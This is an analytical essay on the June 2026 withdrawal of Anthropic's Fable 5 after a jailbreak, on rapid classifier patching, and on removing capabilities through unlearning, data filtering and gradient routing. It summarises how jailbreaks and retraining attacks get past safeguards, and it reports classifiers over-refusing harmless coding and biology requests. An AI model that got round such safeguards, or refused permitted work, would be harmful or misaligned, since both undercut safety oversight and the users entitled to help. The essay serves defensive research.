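Officials feared that the jailbreak would give ordinary users the hacking ability that Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also quotes Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would soon repair the fault so that Fable 5 could return.

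The White House and Anthropic already distrusted each other. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said Anthropic had given Mythos to an organisation abroad with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had cut off the customer, a global telecommunications firm, without being threatened with export controls.

Anthropic objected that officials had misjudged the jailbreak. It said that night that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. When it later tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything and said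 that officials gave no details in their first call. Anthropic also warned that if the government recalled models over a narrow jailbreak, new releases across the industry would essentially stop.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and agreed that the response was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, defended the order before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risk and not from a phone call.

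Anthropic's evidence on the jailbreak is fairly strong, since others can try the same task on the same models. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal protected almost nobody from this technique. But officials had to act before they had those test results. They knew that outsiders had got past the safeguards within three days of launch, and they could reasonably worry that a worse method would follow. Kessler did not publish the evaluation, so it is hard to judge how much more officials knew.

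An agreed way of rating jailbreaks might have shortened the argument. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Going by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these. A rating scale takes little work to prepare, but it speeds up a decision only if the government accepts it before the emergency.

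The same goes for a clear chain of authority. Officials told Fox Business they had heard that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. If the government had already known a deputy with the power to pause a model, Amodei's whereabouts would have mattered much less.

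### Could Anthropic have cut off fewer people?

The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time. The order took effect at once and threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company cut off everyone.

Identity checks in place before launch would have let verified Americans keep access, but they would have been a very large undertaking. A developer can estimate a user's location from a network address, but it needs a passport or similar document to learn their citizenship. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it would have had to collect and protect documents from everyone who wanted to be sure of keeping access. Its business customers would have had to sort their staff by nationality. Foreign users would still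 have lost the model. Such checks seem a poor use of money for a general chatbot, especially as the next order might concern some other group.

Checking organisations is more practical. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). This approach suited Mythos 5 because it had few approved users to begin with. Anthropic could not have made this exception itself on 12 June, because the order contained no exceptions. But a developer that has already vetted its most important customers can suggest such a list in the first phone call instead of two weeks later. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping one for this kind of emergency.

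Anthropic might also have restricted requests by subject instead of restricting who could use Fable 5. It had deliberately set the model's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In principle, it could have widened that margin for a few days to block nearly everything related to software security. This would have disrupted programmers' work, but people using the model for other work could have continued.

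The public accounts don't show whether anyone proposed this during the calls on 12 June. Officials might have rejected it, since a jailbreak works by getting past such filters. Still, an emergency setting that Anthropic had tested before launch would have given both sides a middle option between leaving the model unchanged and switching it off.

### The return on 1 July

Fable 5 stayed offline for more than 18 days. During that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited a little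 longer.

Anthropic has not said how long it took to train and test the classifier, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from building the fix. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards, which presumably made the repair faster. But even with a finished classifier, Anthropic could not bring the model back until the government agreed. Herrera and Nolan reported that senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

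The fix also made the model less useful. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Days after the return, some users said the model now also refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives over the following weeks. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, the classifier added very little safety.

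### What withdrawal costs users

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Few of them can have depended on it heavily after three days, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. O'Brien and colleagues warn about hospitals that have run a model for two years, a much harder case that the Fable 5 withdrawal did not test.

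The effect on trust was larger. Nolan reported that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and pointed out that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Other European politicians made similar arguments for building their own AI. Better rollback tools won't solve this problem and may add to it, because foreign customers have more reason to worry about a model that its developer can switch off in an hour. Clear rules about who may order a withdrawal, and for what reasons, would probably reassure them more.

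Developers also lose trust when they explain a fault too slowly. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the decline of Claude Code, during which users assumed the problem was on their side. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison (2025) praised Anthropic's detailed account of the 2025 bugs but thought its reputation for reliability had "taken a notable hit". A developer can decide in advance, at almost no cost, who will tell customers about a suspected fault and how soon, even if the cause is still unknown.

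People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they missed its warmth and felt they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again.

OpenAI was replacing an old product in August, not responding to an emergency. But a developer that removes a model for safety reasons could face the same reaction, and if it restores the model in response, the harm returns too. Users may even want to keep the traits that make a model harmful. Four months earlier, OpenAI had rolled back a version of this same model because it flattered users. That rollback returned people to a version they already knew, which is probably easier to accept than a new model with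 a different manner. A developer can give notice of a planned removal and keep both models available for a while, but it can do neither in an emergency, so it helps to have a fallback that users have already tried.

**Withdrawals made in error.** A billing mistake, not a safety measure, made Fable 5 unavailable again for about 1.2 hours on 17 July 2026. Anthropic's systems had wrongly started to require usage credits for the model, so people could not select it, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026).

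The harm from a mistaken withdrawal depends heavily on how fast the developer can reverse it. In the earlier invented example, a false alarm that took a model offline for a day cost its users $5 million. If the cost is proportional to the length of the outage, an outage of 1.2 hours would cost $250,000, and one as long as the June withdrawal would cost more than $90 million. A developer that rehearses switching a model off should also rehearse switching it back on, and agree with regulators beforehand on what evidence regulators will need before they allow the model to return.

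## Whether quick patches to safeguards hold

Before Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it retrained one of the model's safeguard classifiers. Developers can prepare for this kind of patch in unusual detail, because most of the steps are the same for any jailbreak. The training can take less than an hour. It is harder to predict how long the patch will keep attackers out, or how much they could do before developers deploy it.

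### From a reported jailbreak to a new classifier

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers meant to stop it from helping anyone make biological weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company planned to repair the classifiers, with a typical patch taking six steps.

1. **Report.** Somebody finds a jailbreak and tells the developer. Anthropic pays outside hackers for such reports through a bug bounty, and it hires firms to watch public forums and black markets.
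2. **Triage.** Staff judge whether the report is genuine and how urgent it is. Anthropic considers how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what a fix would take, and how much the fix would bother legitimate users.
3. **Variants.** A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes many similar ones aimed at other dangerous requests.
4. **Retraining.** The developer trains the classifier on these variants together with harmless requests, so that it learns to tell them apart.
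5. **Testing.** The developer checks the new classifier against attacks it has not seen and counts how many harmless requests it blocks.
6. **Rollout.** The new classifier replaces the old one wherever customers use the model, including on cloud partners' services.

Triage can involve disputes over whether a safeguard failed. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher claimed to have got past its safeguards. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, while the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has since listed the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers are and are not meant to block, which should make some of these disputes quicker to settle.

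*Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can also target the retraining process, so developers have to guard the training examples as well as the model.

### The experiment behind the method

Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed the method in *Rapid Response* (2024). Because even the best defences had failed in public within hours of release, they suggested that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and get good at blocking similar ones afterwards. When Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 for all customers in June 2026, it also said that full robustness is probably impossible for any developer at present, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

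Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six known types of jailbreak. They adapt a defence using a few successful examples of each type, then test it on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions, which stand in for attackers who change their approach. The benchmark also measures how often the adapted system refuses harmless requests. They tried five ways of adapting on three language models, each with a classifier that screens incoming requests. All five methods used a language model to write variants of the example attacks.

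| Method | What the developer changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Adds search patterns that match the wording of attacks | Very good on known types, much worse on altered ones |
| Retraining | Trains the classifier on the variants | Best on both |
| Similarity filter | Adds a simple statistical filter that works on numerical summaries of requests | Much worse on altered types |
| Worked examples | Shows the classifier the five most similar known attacks alongside each request | Less of a drop on altered types |
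| Protective text | Adds a passage to each request before the model reads it | Sometimes better on altered types, but gained little from more variants |

Retraining the classifier after a single example of each type of attack reduced the success rate of known types by a factor of more than 240 and of altered ones by a factor of more than 15. It hardly increased refusals of harmless requests, but Peng and colleagues suspect this was partly because retraining also fitted the classifier to the particular set of harmless requests they used.

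The variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the reported examples alone, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each type, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. A developer can therefore wait until a jailbreak appears before paying for most of the computing, as long as it has already built the system that generates variants from reported examples.

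Real attackers are harder to stop than the attacks in this benchmark. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody probed the new classifier and tried again. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, so they left out detection, which is often the slowest part of a response.

### What Anthropic's own test found

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people it had invited to attack an earlier classifier. It sorted the prompts by date, trained a new classifier on variants of the first half, and tested it on the second half. Attacks succeeded 11% of the time before retraining and 0.53% afterwards.

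Sorting by date makes this a harder test than a random split, because the later prompts reflect what the attackers had learned by then. They had learned it from the old classifier, though, so the test shows that a patch stops the attacks people were already developing, but it is weaker evidence about those they would develop in response to the patch.

Even an attack that rarely works can succeed if it is repeated enough times. If each attempt had a 0.53% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 200 for a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. At 11%, the attacker would need only nine. Two hundred attempts give the developer far more opportunities than nine do to notice and close the account, so the patch is more useful to a developer that watches for repeated failures.

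The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, but deployment sometimes took days. Anthropic expected that it could often complete such a patch in one to ten days. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, gives a looser target of "days to weeks", depending on the threat. Creating and evaluating the classifier takes up about a tenth of a one-day response and a hundredth of a ten-day one, so a developer that wants to respond faster should look first at triage and deployment.

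In the earlier invented example, an unprepared developer needs ten days to deliver a fix, and preparation costs $30 million a year. Preparation is worth the money only if the fix then arrives within about four and a half days. Anthropic's range extends beyond that.

The patch also blocked more harmless requests. On one set of difficult biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse this increase by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data. Without such a fix, a series of quick patches could gradually make the model useless to biologists.

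Some attacks reveal a weakness in the safeguard's design that more examples won't fix. Anthropic allowed weeks to months for repairing these weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case at Anthropic. Two new kinds of attack got past a system that checked requests and answers separately, so the team replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. Testers had found four attacks that got the old system to answer all the test questions in reasonable detail, after an average of 27 hours' work each. They found only one such attack on the new system, after 100 hours, although they also made fewer attempts on it.

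### One day in five to ten

Anthropic relied on fast patching in its argument that Opus 4 was safe to release. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly known on no more than one day in every five to ten. It counted a jailbreak as "publicly known" if anyone could easily find it with an internet search.

That share depends on both how often such jailbreaks appear and how quickly Anthropic fixes them. A limit of one day in ten allows a new public jailbreak every 50 days if each fix takes five days, or every 100 days if each takes ten. Anthropic didn't give separate estimates of how often jailbreaks would appear and how long fixes would take, so it is hard to tell how much of its confidence came from quick fixes.

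Anthropic could accept this much exposure because it believes, based on discussions with biosecurity experts, that somebody without specialist training would need help for weeks or months to make a biological weapon, asking dozens of questions along the way. If a jailbreak were available one day in ten, an attacker would have nine days of access during a 90-day project. An attacker whose experiment failed on a day without access would have to wait, try to find a new jailbreak, or continue without help.

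But nine days might be enough for someone who saves up questions. Anthropic also conceded that an attacker might get a complete plan in a short time and carry it out alone. It considered this much less likely than a long series of questions and left it out of its main analysis, though it said the classifiers reduce this risk too. Peng and colleagues had warned that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm.

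The assumption probably gets weaker as models improve, because a user who gets a better plan has fewer questions to ask later. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, which it did not say of Opus 4 in 2025.

Anthropic's second reason for comfort in 2025 was that jailbreaks tended to make a model's answers worse. This no longer holds for the best models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 28 jailbreaks reduced the scores of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but those of Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting by only 7.7%. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that it is safe.

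### How long patches have lasted

In its February 2026 risk report, nine months after the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic compared its forecast with what had happened. It knew of no universal jailbreak of these classifiers that had become public, so the record was better than one day in ten. However, bounty hunters and outside testers had found some privately, and these took longer to fix than the company had hoped. It was still working on the most recent one, and it did not publish the repair times.

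The good public record therefore seems to be due more to how few people found a jailbreak, and to their willingness to report it, than to fast patching. There may also have been jailbreaks that Anthropic never heard about. The firms it hired to search private forums found none, but Anthropic admits that they may not have gotten into the right forums.

Zhu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether old attacks stay blocked. They tried their 28 jailbreaks, most of which came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards, on the latest classifier that Anthropic had deployed. Most of the jailbreaks almost never worked, but a few succeeded more than half the time, and the strongest succeeded in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The test used only 25 harmful biology prompts, so the percentages are rough. Still, it suggests that a classifier can block most known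 attacks and still fail to stop a determined attacker who has the right method.

New defences can also look better at launch than they do a few months later. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called this a first for Anthropic's approach. By May, Zhu and colleagues had reported a universal jailbreak that worked on Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

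Anthropic says many of the jailbreaks it has seen exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may also stop others that nobody has reported. Patches would then be more durable than one would expect from a count of fixed jailbreaks. But Anthropic has published no record of how long its patches last, so p in the earlier formula remains a guess. The 20-fold reduction in its 2025 test can't replace that guess, because it applies to single attempts and an attacker can make many.

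A patch to a classifier protects only the conversations that the classifier reads. Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through its own platform, Amazon's and Google's to check that all three block the same things. But from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No patch could have protected those exchanges, however quickly Anthropic made it. An inventory of every route to the model would have cost far less than the classifiers.

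Anthropic has become less confident about that period. In February it rated the risk of catastrophe from known types of biological and chemical weapons as very low. Its August report raised that rating to low, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### What it costs to stay ready

Fast patching needs a permanent organisation. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* describes one that Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) built on the model of antivirus software. Like antivirus software, it doesn't promise immunity. It has a system that turns news of attacks into new protections, a platform for collecting and monitoring data, and a release system that updates the filters without interrupting customers.

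Bounties are probably the smallest expense. In 2025, Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and it calculated that a skilled hacker who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour from the top reward. By February 2026, it was paying up to $45,000 and had averaged more than 100 active hackers a month. If a jailbreak now takes 100 hours to find, as one did in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the $45,000 reward is only $450 an hour. A developer whose safeguards improve has to keep raising its bounties, or hackers will switch to more worthwhile work.

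Anthropic had planned to search past conversations for successful jailbreaks with slower, more accurate classifiers, but by February 2026 it had given this lower priority because the results were not "actionable enough". That left it more dependent on people who choose to report the jailbreaks they find, which attackers don't do. Its decision in June to store Fable 5 traffic for 30 days suggests that it later saw more value in such records.

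Staff have to triage reports, check variants and run tests. Anthropic also wants more staff to look for jailbreaks, and one of its goals, which Mowshowitz quotes, is an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all the bounty hunters combined.

The largest drawbacks can come from the classifier itself. Anthropic's first version added 23% to the computing needed to run a model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the refusals to 0.05%, and Anthropic puts the new system's extra computing at about 1%. The extra computing fell mainly because a very lightweight first check sends only suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier.

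The table applies these figures to a hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models and answers 10 billion requests. Each blocked request costs the user $1 in lost time, and the developer pays 20 full bounties and employs 20 people at $500,000 each.

| Yearly cost | With the first classifier | With the 2026 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bounties | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
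| Monitoring (invented) | $3 million | $3 million |
| Staff | $10 million | $10 million |
| Computing | $230 million | $10 million |
| Blocked users | $38 million | $5 million |
| Total | $281.9 million | $28.9 million |

Only the first three rows, about $14 million, are the cost of being able to patch quickly. The other two are the cost of having a classifier at all, so readiness is fairly cheap for a developer that would run one anyway. With the harm figures from the earlier example, readiness would be worth the $14 million a year even if each patch took a week.

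The comparison also shows why the budget should include research on better classifiers. A developer that could afford to run the first version on only some of its traffic could run the second on all of it.

### Starting with a broad block

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost every biology question and passed it to a weaker model. On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

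The work resembled a jailbreak patch, but it took several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to generate the classifier's training examples, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts for comments. It then produced new data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and ambiguous research. Much of the effort went into deciding what to allow, which a faster training system wouldn't have sped up.

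If Anthropic had waited for a more precise classifier before launching Fable 5, everyone would have got the model weeks or months later, including programmers and others with no interest in biology. Instead, for about two months, people who asked about their lab results or a biology lesson often got an answer from a weaker model. This was a real but modest drawback, since they still got an answer.

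A broad block's mistakes are also easier to find, because customers who are wrongly blocked complain, and the developer can take its time fixing them. If the block starts out narrow, the developer learns of its mistakes from attackers, if at all, and has to fix them in a hurry. Starting broad and narrowing later is probably better whenever a missed attack could be catastrophic and the blocked users have a reasonable substitute.

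Narrowing the block can still give attackers new ways to get around it, because they can pretend to be asking about any topic the classifier allows. Anthropic's announcement includes no figure for how well the narrower classifier resists jailbreaks. Developers should test a loosened safeguard against past attacks as thoroughly as a tightened one.

Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development because it passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Retraining can do little about many of these requests. Scientists who make a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so their questions can be the same as an attacker's. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know who is asking. Anthropic already exempts some vetted users of its other models from the classifiers, including up to 10,000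 at one large life sciences company. Each exemption takes staff time to check. It also creates an account that attackers would want to steal, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked login keys.

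## Whether a dangerous capability can be removed, before release or after

Retraining a classifier does not change the model it protects, so an attacker who gets past the retrained classifier can still use all the model's abilities. Removing the dangerous ability would be a more lasting fix. Researchers have tried this on finished models for years, with little success. They have done better with models they prepared for it during training, but those models are far smaller than the ones companies sell.

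### Why refusing is different from being unable

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Refusal training comes afterwards and leaves the model's knowledge in place, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says of the company's own safeguards.

A developer can't simply find dangerous knowledge in a model and delete it, because each training text slightly adjusts weights throughout the network, and the same weights serve many subjects. Weights that help a model explain how a virus enters a cell probably also help it explain vaccines, and perhaps write clear English. When some researchers removed the neurons most closely tied to a concept, the models quickly relearned it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Gradient Routing*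 that this happens because the right part of a network is so hard to identify after training.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is extra training meant to make a finished model lose some of its knowledge and keep the rest. The developer collects a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of other texts. One simple method then trains the model to minimise

−(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set)

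Because of the minus sign, training rewards the model for getting worse at the dangerous subject, and α is the weight the developer gives to everything else. A more advanced method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), scrambles the network's internal signals when the network processes dangerous material and is meant to preserve them otherwise. Developers can also train the model on wrong answers.

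After such training, models often do badly on questions about the subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted to know whether the knowledge had gone or was only hidden. They define removal strictly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose the true date had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which of the two years the model once learned. If Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the condition is

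I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Since nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, Deeb and Roger devised a test. They collected facts that are hard to work out from one another, such as the years of events in the 20th century, and tried to make a model unlearn them all. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the remaining fifth. The retraining data didn't include those answers, so if the model did well, they must still have been in its weights.

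The experiments tested three unlearning methods, mainly on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. When the targeted knowledge came from pretraining, retraining brought the unlearned models to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Lucky guesses inflate this figure somewhat, because the questions were multiple choice. Harsher unlearning didn't prevent the recovery. In one test it reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates it had been trained to forget.

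Unlearning worked better on knowledge that the model had acquired late. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people in a separate round of training, then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so very little of the knowledge can have survived. The test covered only one set of facts, but it suggests that developers can remove knowledge more easily if they add it separately.

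Newer research still finds that retraining can reverse unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on only ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. It also reports that unlearning can teach a model to treat words from the forget set as a trigger, so that it gives worse answers to harmless questions containing them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retested several well-known methods, including some designed to resist retraining, and found that none did. In May 2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still described the reason for this weakness as poorly understood.

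However, most of these tests assume an attacker who can retrain the model, which users of a hosted model usually can't do. Against attackers who can only write prompts, suppressing knowledge after training may work about as well as leaving it out of the training data. A developer could patch a hosted model with unlearning, much as it would with extra refusal training. This is riskier if customers can train the model on their own documents, because even training on harmless documents can bring the knowledge back.

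### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model is never trained on a subject, there is less to remove later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with texts related to biological weapons and some without. It used published facts that experts consider a safe stand-in for dangerous ones. (This Kyle O'Brien is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.)

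Their filter had two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This stage used almost no computing and cleared more than 90% of the documents. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and decide which to remove, which took 0.83% as much computing as training the main model. The most cautious version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, including many harmless ones.

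The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. On the hazardous biology questions, they scored close to chance when they had no list of possible answers to compare. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and they still lagged behind the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's signals on dangerous subjects.

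Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. An attacker would also need suitable texts and some skill in training models. Filtering is therefore a much better defence against a novice who needs the model's help than against a trained biologist working with a programmer.

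In their own test, Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict the structure and behaviour of proteins. The models had up to 3 billion weights. The larger the model, the more ability the filter removed and the more it cost to restore, but even the largest needed at most about $80 of computing. By a common rule of thumb, that is less than half a percent of the computing used to train it. The filter's effect was also uneven. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the filter had reduced the largest model's ability for only one viral family, the retroviruses.

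Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may work better. A news article about farming might contain one sentence about a disease, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant words, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. An attacker would need 13 times as much text to undo token filtering as to undo RMU.

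Filtering tokens about a subject out of a model's training data can make it easier to teach the model to refuse questions on that subject, even though the model knows less about it. Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, a token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no notable increase in other refusals. A model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

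#### Errors in the filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect from an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter eliminated a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss in other capabilities. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

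The researchers tried adding a second check to their filter, using the classifier that had scored best on artificial test documents. With this check, the filtered model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than the unfiltered one, which they discovered only by training a model on the filtered data. A developer that makes the same mistake with a large model may not find out until it has paid for the training run.

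Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage. An agent that can search the web may find some of the missing information by itself. The developer of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by giving vetted scientists a database of the removed material and keeping it from everyone else.

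Some developers already filter the training data of models they release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for its 2025 open-weight model describes removing harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. The developers of two biological models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, left out many viral sequences. But EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, pointed out in its 2025 summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that no developer had published how it filtered, how much it removed and what difference this made. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether filtering works as well in the largest models as in the experiments.

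### Giving the knowledge its own compartment

Filtering the training data withholds dangerous knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Gradient routing lets the model learn it but concentrates it in one part of the network, which the developer can later switch off. Of all the methods, this is the clearest case of doing extra work in advance so that a capability can be removed quickly.

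In ordinary training, the network predicts each next token in a text, and the training program measures the error. The program then works backwards through the network to calculate a gradient for each weight, which is how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Gradient routing controls which weights a text can change. In simplified form, the rule for weight j after the network reads text x is

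new weight = old weight − η × m(j, x) × g(j, x)

Here g is the gradient, η is the step size, and m is a mask that the developer chooses. Training on the text updates the weight if m is 1 and leaves it unchanged if m is 0. Ordinary training sets m to 1 everywhere.

Cloud and colleagues use this rule in three steps, which they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add extra neurons to some layers of a new network. During training, they route the dangerous material to those neurons and limit what the original ones learn from it. Finally, they delete the extra neurons and train the network briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

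They tested this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, routing only 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons at first worsened the model's predictions on all kinds of text. After the repair and a little retraining on virology, its error was still 0.18 higher than before on virology texts and only 0.03 higher on ordinary ones. The difference was almost as large when they excluded the 20 words from the calculation, so the neurons had collected more than those words.

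#### Why imperfect labels can be enough

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the routed texts have made the extra neurons good at virology, they also help predict unlabelled virology texts. The error on those texts is then already small, so the rest of the network learns less about virology from them. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the network's internal signals, and "Oregon", "Sacramento" and other related words also became associated with it.

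Absorption gives routing an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the whole network can learn from it. With routing, much of what the model learns from that document may still end up in the removable part.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved Cloud and colleagues' method by blocking changes to the weights instead of signals passing between neurons. The new version reserves a small part of the network for the dangerous subject and treats each text according to its label.

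| Label | Parts the network uses to predict | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | All | Only the reserved part |
| Harmless | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unclear | All | All |

The network still works after the developer deletes the reserved part, because it was trained on harmless texts with that part switched off. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million. This leakage shrank as the models got larger, though the largest in that test had just 64 million weights.

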